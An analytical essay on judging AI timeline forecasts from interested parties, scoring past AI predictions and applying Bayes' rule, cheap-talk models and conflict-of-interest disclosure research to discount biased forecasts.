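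Successful forecasts are easy to forget because they come to look obvious. One of the best-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list was "pervasive business use of computers", which hardly sounds like a prediction now. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* describes an assessment that found about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) at least partly right. One success was limited-access roads, which drivers now take for granted.

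Other forecasts are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This could be true of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. It also complains that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that nobody recorded what an ordinary well-informed person would have predicted at the time. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a success rate of 40% is impressive.

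Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. Mullins found 761 that were specific enough to assess but could determine the outcomes of only 435, of which 152 succeeded. The success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20% to 63%, depending on how many of the 326 forecasts with unknown outcomes succeeded.

A forecaster's score also depends on who does the grading, as Ray Kurzweil's record shows. In 1999 Kurzweil, an inventor who promotes the idea that computing will transform humanity, published predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing two extra years. The volunteers rated 42% as true or weakly true. Kurzweil graded himself at 102 out of 108 (94%) in one review and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another. The programmer Dan Luu, who grades strictly, gives him 7%.

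Armstrong and colleagues think getting 42% right is impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. They are less impressed by Kurzweil's marking of his own predictions, since someone who believes he was nearly always right won't learn much from his mistakes. They would therefore trust his method of extending trends in computing more than his personal judgement.

Professional futurists may also be lenient with themselves. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67% on their own forecasts. When he graded Kahn and Wiener's list, trying to be strict, he gave them 49%, close to Albright's figure. Kott and Perconti, who concluded that long-term forecasts are accurate enough to guide military research spending, held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, which has a budget of more than $1 billion. Their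 ten judges were all civilian employees of the Army, so they had a reason to hope for a high score, though they may have been scrupulous.

### What base rate is left

There is no usable base rate for proponents, because nobody has compared a large sample of their forecasts with those of neutral people. For technology forecasts in general, the reviews suggest that roughly 15% to 40% of long-range forecasts come true close to the predicted date. The figure is closer to half if a forecast counts as correct when the technology exists by the deadline, and it may be higher for computing.

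For a forecast made at the end of 2026 that AGI will arrive at the end of 2030, "close" would mean between late 2029 and early 2032. A reader who knew nothing else about the forecast might give that range a probability of about a third. This is a reason to be less certain of the date, but it doesn't determine how to divide the other two-thirds between earlier, later and never. The forecasts whose events never happened suggest putting more of it on later or never, but the record on solar power is a reason to leave some for earlier.

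AGI may also not be one of the more predictable computing technologies. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between goals that need only "grind", meaning steady work and resources, and goals that need "insight". Chips got faster through grind, and their progress was easy to predict. Their example of insight is solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote in 2014, and they asked how anyone could predict the date of a solution. If building AGI takes insights of that kind, they argue, forecasts of its arrival are much less reliable and should allow for a much wider range of dates.

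## Scoring the dated predictions of AI advocates and sceptics

Many predictions about AI have reached their target dates since 2020, so we can use them to test whether people who promote AI predict it worse than neutral people do. Old forecasts about reactors and driverless cars can't show this. Nearly all of these AI predictions concern benchmarks, revenue or products rather than AGI, but people with and without a stake sometimes predicted the same event, so we can at least compare them on those questions.

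### How to score a record

Anyone can make a forecaster look brilliant or foolish by choosing which predictions to check. A fair scorer takes the first four of these steps before looking up any outcomes:

1. Choose the sources, such as every interview a person gave in 2024, and list all the dated predictions in them, including the dull ones.
2. Copy the exact wording, along with the date, any probability and any conditions.
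3. Decide what will count as right and what will earn partial credit.
4. Do the same for people who favour other strategies, using the same questions if possible.
5. Record the size of each error and its direction. If the event still hasn't happened, record the smallest error that is now possible.
6. Compare the results with a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue.

The direction of a forecaster's errors matters because a reader can correct for errors that always go the same way. Suppose one forecaster's dates are always two years too early, while another's are two years too early half the time and two years too late the rest. Both miss by two years on average. A reader can correct the first forecaster's dates by adding two years, but no single adjustment would correct all of the second's.

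Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered the same questions about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
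|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

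The respondents' forecasts were too high for bug fixing and public concern, but too low for cybersecurity, computer use and revenue. If they had been exaggerating AI across the board, all of these forecasts would have been too high. They underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, but also because many of them extrapolated growth of two or three times, when revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

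Overestimating public concern may be a more typical mistake for people who worry about AI. Lifland and colleagues call the same mistake the biggest predictive error in *AI 2027*, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure of public concern.

### Company leaders and sceptics

The next table lists some well-known predictions to practise scoring on. People remember them because they were bold, so they can't show which side is more accurate overall.

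| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Too early |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object moves when you push the table under it | Wrong within about a year |
| Bryan Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get As on five of six of his economics exams by 2029 | GPT-4 got its first A two months later |
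| Gary Marcus, March 2024 | Several models as good as GPT-4 by the end of the year, but no massive advance | First part right, second part arguable |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the industry |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 | No agreed test |

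Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. A year later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That supports the forecast for Anthropic, but doesn't show that the company had reached 90% by the deadline a year earlier.

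Anthropic is also about the most favourable case in the industry, because it makes the coding tool, its engineers can use new models before anyone else, and much of its software is recent. In April 2025 Google, which has far more engineers, said that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. The figure for all software very probably didn't reach 90% within the next five months. Amodei therefore erred in the direction that helps a company selling coding tools, though nobody has measured by how much.

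Even a correct forecast that AI will write 90% of code could mislead readers about how much faster engineers will work. If engineers spend a third of their time writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that work but none of their other tasks, they save 30% of their time. That makes them only about 1.4 times as fast.

OpenAI's planned AI research intern is harder to score. Sam Altman announced it as an internal goal, alongside a "true" automated researcher by March 2028, and said the company might totally fail. Given that warning, we can't assume he gave it a probability above 50%. He also didn't say in the announcement what an intern must be able to do, so anyone who picks a test now will already know what OpenAI's systems can and can't do.

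Musk's misses are clearer, because even the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest, put AGI years away when his 2020 deadline passed. Musk was warning about AI in 2020, signed a call for a six-month pause in 2023 and was running his own AI company by 2024. His dates were early throughout, so promoting a single strategy doesn't explain them.

The sceptics' worst predictions were about what language models could never do, or not for many years. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that no text contained the relevant facts about tables. Caplan, who had just seen ChatGPT get a D, gave AI six years to improve. Marcus did better by predicting only the rest of the year. But his "no massive advance" is vague, and graders could disagree about whether OpenAI's first reasoning model, released that September, counts as one.

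Marcus has since agreed to a much more precise test with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing long programs without bugs. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He may have accepted poor odds for the sake of a public test, so the bet doesn't show that he was that confident.

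Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is almost due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true, under a definition that the author first had to make more precise. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted intermediate steps, which would have let outsiders see a year ago whether the company was on course.

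### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right, with three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he had predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025, and an expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Both wrong dates were too late, whereas one would expect an alarmist's to be too early. But Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

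The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

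So neither had a median of 2027 at publication. They had thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), but their medians were later because they also gave some probability to much later dates. In January 2026 the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians or model results, which exaggerated how far the authors had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved between two and three years later.

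Outside criticism contributed to the later dates. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Part of the authors' model used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given success rate. The authors put about 40% of their probability on a curve in which the first doubling of this horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then:

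4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. titotal points out that on this curve, superhuman coders would arrive before the end of 2029 even if AI in 2025 could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond.

A curve can be absurd in the long run and still approximate a few years fairly well. But the 10% figure had a large effect on the result, and the authors had given little argument for it and no uncertainty range. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and in July 2025 he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He had not fully trusted the model even at publication, when its median for superhuman coders was December 2028 and his own was 2030.

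In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the forecasts forward again. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A stake in the forecast could influence this sort of judgement, since no measurement establishes where the threshold should be.

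Forecasters at FutureSearch, a company that had made its own version of the original model, saw the same events but changed their forecast less. They had expected superhuman coders in 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the scenario's parallels with reality as unnerving, but moves the date only to 2031. The *AI 2027* team had drifted towards FutureSearch's position during 2025, then moved away from it again in April.

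In 2025 the authors published later dates even though these hurt their message that governments should prepare urgently. Someone who chose dates for effect would probably have stayed at 2027 or said nothing, so this is good evidence that the authors meant what they said. It is weaker evidence against a sincere bias, because a forecaster whose dates are always three years too early will still move them later when progress slows and earlier when it speeds up.

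Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

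The 65% comes from averaging the predictions by category. Averaging them individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, which made their forecast look less accurate. A critic in Second Thoughts thought even 65% was generous, because it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the measure most important to the argument, how much AI was speeding up AI research, progress had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is true but doesn't answer the point about research.

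The evidence then quickly became more favourable to the authors. By August they estimated overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic that AI's acceleration of AI progress, the measure furthest behind in February, was five months ahead of the scenario. This was also a failure for the group's own model, which in August had given such a large acceleration by November a very low probability. The authors expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026.

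The group changed the wording of its forecasts in August 2026, which matters for scoring future ones. Before then, it hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. It now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An older date and a newer one may therefore differ partly because the group was forecasting different things.

### The 2022 tournament

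The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly had no AI product to sell and no campaign to run. They and a group of experts, 169 people in all, forecast 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

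| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the probabilities across all four questions raises that ratio to about 65, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. Faster progress in language models probably caused all four, so the evidence is closer to one surprise than to four.

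The superforecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

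In all these cases the experts were more optimistic about the technology than the superforecasters were. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. So the experts' better results on AI don't show that they were free of bias. People who choose to study a technology may be too hopeful about it and still predict its progress more accurately than outsiders if it advances unusually fast.

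The median of all forecasts in the tournament was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly.

Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with professional forecasters. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. Steinhardt's own forecasts in a second contest, for 2023, were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning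 he had given a lower score a 41% chance, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Seeing how wrong the first forecasts had been probably helped him. Other AI experts in the second contest underestimated progress by more than the professional forecasters did, the reverse of what happened in the tournament.

### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, the subject of the dispute described earlier, also seems to have erred on the late side. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and how quickly the industry was closing the gap. The gap closes in two ways, because companies buy more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of it. Measuring everything in powers of ten:

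years to wait = gap / (yearly growth in computing power + yearly improvement in algorithms)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Suppose transformative AI would have needed 10³⁵ with the algorithms of the time, a gap of 12 powers of ten. If the computing power used for training grows tenfold every three years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, transformative AI would arrive after about 26 years, in 2046. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months, it would arrive after about 15 years, in 2035, so uncertainty about this one rate can move the date by more than a decade.

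Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) calls the premises of Cotra's Bio Anchors report impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Alexander puts most of the blame on the estimate of algorithmic progress. AGI hasn't arrived, so the twenty years is the gap between Cotra's forecast and more recent ones. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050, assuming AGI comes at all. The report's account of how AI would improve can be checked against events, but its date can't be yet.

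A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast date in advance. The commenter thought that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do, not to deceit, and noted that she later shortened her timeline in the same direction as opinion around her.

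Alexander had considered this and doubted it. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote, so she had little room to choose. She openly rounded its figure down, but rounding it up would still have given a date much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update changed about five other things, each bringing the date forward, so she must have had room to choose elsewhere. Both points seem right. The missing research is enough to explain most of the error, but the update shows that a reasonable person could have built the same model and got an earlier date. If there was any pressure on Cotra, it was towards a later date, even though critics of AI safety often accuse her organisation of alarmism.

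### From benchmarks to AGI

The superforecasters and Steinhardt's professional forecasters had little to gain from predicting late dates, yet they still badly underestimated AI progress, so having a stake in the forecast is only one source of error. Forecasters can also err because they lack specialist knowledge or because they tend to bet against dramatic change, a habit that serves them well in most fields.

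How accurately someone predicts benchmark scores doesn't tell us much about whether to believe their AGI date. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, for example, can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for AGI, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI can replace workers.

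People with excellent records can also disagree enormously. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) was co-written by someone who had finished 15th of about 10,000 in a technology forecasting tournament and won around $4,200 in the 2022 one. Lifland, who now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, also has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The two forecasts could both be right, because the 2023 paper concerns AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, but that would be surprising.

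Lifland's experience shows the risk of correcting for other people's bias. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he used a rule of thumb that people who work on AI and AI safety are biased, or selected, towards short timelines. The rule was reasonable, and he may well have been right about the selection. A year later he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and he began moving his median towards the forecasts of the people he had been discounting.

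## Adjusting a stated forecast, with worked examples

When a forecaster has a stake, readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to settle on a belief between ignoring the forecast and accepting it in full. This lets them allow for the stake without losing whatever the forecaster knows. The probabilities and ratios in the AI examples below are illustrative, and readers should substitute their own.

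Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2031, and an advocate of urgent action then says that it will. The reader needs to estimate how likely the advocate was to say this if AGI really will arrive by 2031, and how likely if it won't. Nobody can see the future, but if AGI is coming by 2031 there are probably more signs of it now, so even a biased observer should be somewhat more likely to predict it. Say the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which measures how far the statement should move a listener:

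new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance equals odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.64, and converting back gives 0.64/1.64, or 39%. The table compares the advocate with three other speakers who make the same forecast.

| Who says "AGI by 2031" | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
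| The advocate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| A neutral source | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Someone who nearly always predicts early dates | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 31% |
| Someone equally likely to be the advocate or the neutral source | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 46% |

A forecast of AGI by 2031 is better evidence from the neutral source than from the advocate. The neutral source is less likely to make that forecast if it is true, but much less likely to make it if it is false. For the speaker in the last row, the reader should average the probabilities before dividing. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 2.5, which is too high.

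None of these forecasts lowers the reader's estimate below 30%. A speaker's stake can make a forecast of early AGI nearly worthless as evidence, but the forecast would be evidence against early AGI only if the speaker were more likely to make it when AGI is far away than when it is near. An example would be a company that makes bold predictions only when its research is going badly.

The two probabilities are guesses, but the advocate's track record can improve them. If the advocate had predicted nine of ten past events that happened on time and six of ten that didn't, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.6. Small errors don't matter much, since any ratio between 1.2 and 2 would leave the reader between 34% and 46%.

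### Statements against interest

Suppose the same advocate says that AGI will arrive after 2031, which makes urgent action harder to justify. The reader thinks the advocate would say this with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The reader already gave arrival after 2031 a 70% chance, or odds of 2.33. Multiplying those odds by 8 gives 18.7, or a probability of 95%.

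The advocate's early forecast moved the reader by only 9 percentage points because the reader expected it. The late forecast is surprising, and hard to explain unless the advocate has seen good evidence. The same is true when a critic known for calling AI overhyped says AGI will arrive by 2030.

Sometimes a statement is against the speaker's interest only when compared with what they usually say. If an advocate has said "2028" for years and now says "2031", a reader who had already allowed for the advocate's bias should probably move their own date later, even though 2031 is still early.

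The answer depends heavily on the 0.05. If that figure were 0.1, the ratio would fall to 4 and the reader would end at 90%. One reason to raise it is that people can gain credibility by admitting something inconvenient. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research finding that people regard managers who give bad news about future earnings as more credible, at least in the short term. An advocate who understands this might concede a year or two to be believed about everything else.

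The speaker's interests may also have changed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, report that stock analysts whose banks had helped the companies they covered sell shares or bonds made about 11,000 recommendations in roughly nine years. Fewer than 250 of these were "sell" or "strong sell". Such rare recommendations look like strong statements against interest, but of the 154 from analysts whose banks had handled share sales, 69 date from 2002, when regulators were investigating analysts' conflicts of interest. Morgan Stanley's analysts issued 22 of them while the bank was trying to repair its reputation, so by then a "sell" may have served the bank's interests.

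### Forecasters who share their sources

If a second advocate also predicts AGI by 2031, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 again, moving from 39% to 49%, only if the two advocates reached their views independently. Suppose instead that they read the same reports and talk to the same people. Once the first has predicted AGI by 2031, the second might do so with probability 0.95 if AGI will arrive by then and 0.9 if it won't. The ratio is then 1.06, and the reader should move only to about 40%.

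The error from treating repeated forecasts as independent grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Ten independent advocates, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the reader's probability from 30% to 96%. If nine of them are repeating the first, it should rise only to 39%.

In experiments, people often treat repeated reports of one expert's view as if they came from separate experts. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 Americans fake news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and others read four that all cited the same one. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. The two groups' average agreement that the economy would improve differed by only 2 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Both averages were at least 13 points higher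 than that of people who had read one article on each side.

The participants had mostly noticed who the articles cited. They might reasonably have thought that four journalists had each checked the expert's credentials, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax policy, written by students who clearly couldn't have checked anything. This time the difference was only 1 point.

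Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, also found that many people count the same information twice. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median participant scored 0.68. Roughly doubling participants' earnings hardly changed this, but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0. Drawing people's attention to the independent signals behind the reports also had a large effect on their beliefs.

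A reader can avoid double counting by tracing each AI forecast to its evidence and counting each piece once. The AI Futures Project based its 2027 date mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. A reader who has already counted that estimate should give weight only to what the group added, such as its argument for how a faster company becomes a fully automated one. Another forecaster who cites the AI Futures Project may add very little new evidence.

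### Adjusting a date

When someone gives a date instead of a yes-or-no forecast, a reader can multiply the predicted wait by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in a reference class. Suppose that in December 2026 a company building AGI says it needs three years, which means December 2029. If similar projects typically took 1.4 times as long as planned, the corrected wait is:

3 × 1.4 = 4.2 years, or early 2031

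But AI has also reached some milestones much sooner than forecasters expected. If the reader chooses those forecasts as the reference class, and events typically took 0.6 times as long as predicted, the answer is:

3 × 0.6 = 1.8 years, or autumn 2028

The two corrections move the date in opposite directions and differ by more than two years. The direction depends on the choice of reference class, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which correction is right. Builders' schedules seem to be the better class for a company's roadmap, and past forecasts of AI progress seem better for the field as a whole. Many of those forecasts came from outsiders with nothing to promote, so their errors may be a poor guide to a builder's.

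A reader who can't choose might average the two, which gives three years again. The builder's forecast still needs correcting, because the reader should be much less sure of the date than the builder is and should give substantial probability to both 2028 and 2031.

The ratio applies to the time remaining, so the reader must recalculate as time passes. If the company says in December 2027 that it needs two more years, it is on schedule, and the 1.4 ratio gives a date in autumn 2030. If it still says three years, its schedule has slipped by a full year over the past year, and that slip is better evidence about this company than any average of other projects.

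### How much a biased adviser can convey

These calculations treat the speaker's habits as fixed, but speakers can change what they say when they expect listeners to discount it. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which any message is as easy to send as any other and the listener can't check it. In the best-known model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an adviser knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to act as if the truth were somewhat different. The paper shows that the adviser will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that more information can get through as the two people's interests become more similar.

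Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and an adviser knows the date. The listener wants to prepare for the true date, but the adviser wants the listener to prepare for a date two years earlier. If the listener believed any exact date the adviser gave, the adviser would always subtract two years. The listener would learn to add two years back, so the adviser would subtract four, and so on until the listener could learn nothing from an exact date.

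A vaguer forecast can still be credible. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes, gives a method by which the adviser can credibly say either "within 14 years" or "in 14 to 20 years". The listener prepares for the middle of the stated range, which is year 7 or year 17. If AGI will really arrive in year 15, the adviser would like the listener to prepare for year 13. The adviser therefore truthfully says "in 14 to 20 years", because that makes the listener prepare four years later than the adviser wants, while the only available lie, "within 14 years", would make them prepare six years too early.

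In this model, *n* different messages are possible only if:

2 × *n* × (*n* − 1) × bias / range < 1

With a one-year bias and a 20-year range, the adviser can use three messages, covering intervals of 10.7, 6.7 and 2.7 years. If the bias is five years (a quarter of the range) or more, nothing the adviser says is informative. The intervals are always widest at the end the adviser favours. An advocate of early dates therefore conveys less by saying "soon" than by saying "late", which is another reason to take statements against interest seriously.

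*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that the model's equilibria exist, but gives a correct proof of the same theorem. The model's assumptions are a bigger problem when applying it to AI forecasts. It assumes that the listener knows exactly how biased the adviser is, which readers of AI forecasts don't, and that the adviser has no reputation to lose. The model also always allows an outcome in which the listener ignores everything the adviser says and the adviser, knowing this, talks at random.

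A forecaster with a quantitative model may be able to convey more. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies speakers who face a penalty, such as guilt or legal risk, for departing from a private reference point like an analyst's valuation model. Their reports can vary smoothly instead of falling into a few ranges, and even a small penalty can let the listener infer nearly the whole truth. The speaker still exaggerates, often enormously, but speakers with different information exaggerate by different amounts, so the listener can work back from the report to what the speaker knows. This works only if the listener understands the speaker's incentives very well. The report may also reproduce the model's errors, and Bertomeu notes that the forecaster may already have influenced the reference point by choosing how to specify the model.

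### How well readers correct for bias

In these models, a sophisticated listener always corrects for the adviser's stake by the right amount, but real people usually correct too little, even when the adviser discloses the stake. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off.

Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins, worth an average of $18.16 each. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. In some cases, they told the estimator in large bold type that the adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

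Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 when nobody disclosed the conflict of interest and $24.16 when the note disclosed it. Estimators who received the high advice answered $16.81 on average without disclosure and $18.14 with it, a difference that could be chance. The $18.14 average was almost exactly right, but only because the advisers' exaggeration offset most people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual answers were off by an average of $6.69 with disclosure and $5.14 without it.

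A second experiment avoided this problem because its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had extra information, including the sale prices of comparable houses.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
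| Average estimate | $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

When advisers disclosed their stake, they gave figures about $52,000 above what they privately believed, and estimators took off only about $26,000. Estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but the advisers' extra exaggeration offset this. The two average estimates, $221,000 and $230,000, could differ by chance, but estimators earned significantly less with disclosure.

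*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can lead to worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. An AI executive who begins with "of course, I'm biased" may therefore give a more biased forecast than one who doesn't mention it.

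Warnings may also fail because people can't ignore a number once they have heard it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low, but this warning did not significantly change how much the suggestion influenced them. A reader of AI forecasts can reduce the problem by writing down their own probability before looking at anyone else's.

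These results don't show that disclosure is useless. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that experiments have had mixed results, and that in some the harm was smaller when people got feedback or advisers could face sanctions. But it argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. AI forecasters with a stake are often sincere, which makes it harder to know how much to discount their forecasts.

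Professional investors show that people can learn to correct for an adviser's stake in the advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared trades above $50,000, mostly made by institutions, with trades below $20,000, mostly made by individuals. Fewer than 5% of analysts' recommendations were negative, so a sensible investor would read each recommendation as less favourable than it sounds.

| Recommendation from an analyst without ties to the company | Large investors | Small investors |
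|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Did nothing unusual | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did nothing unusual |
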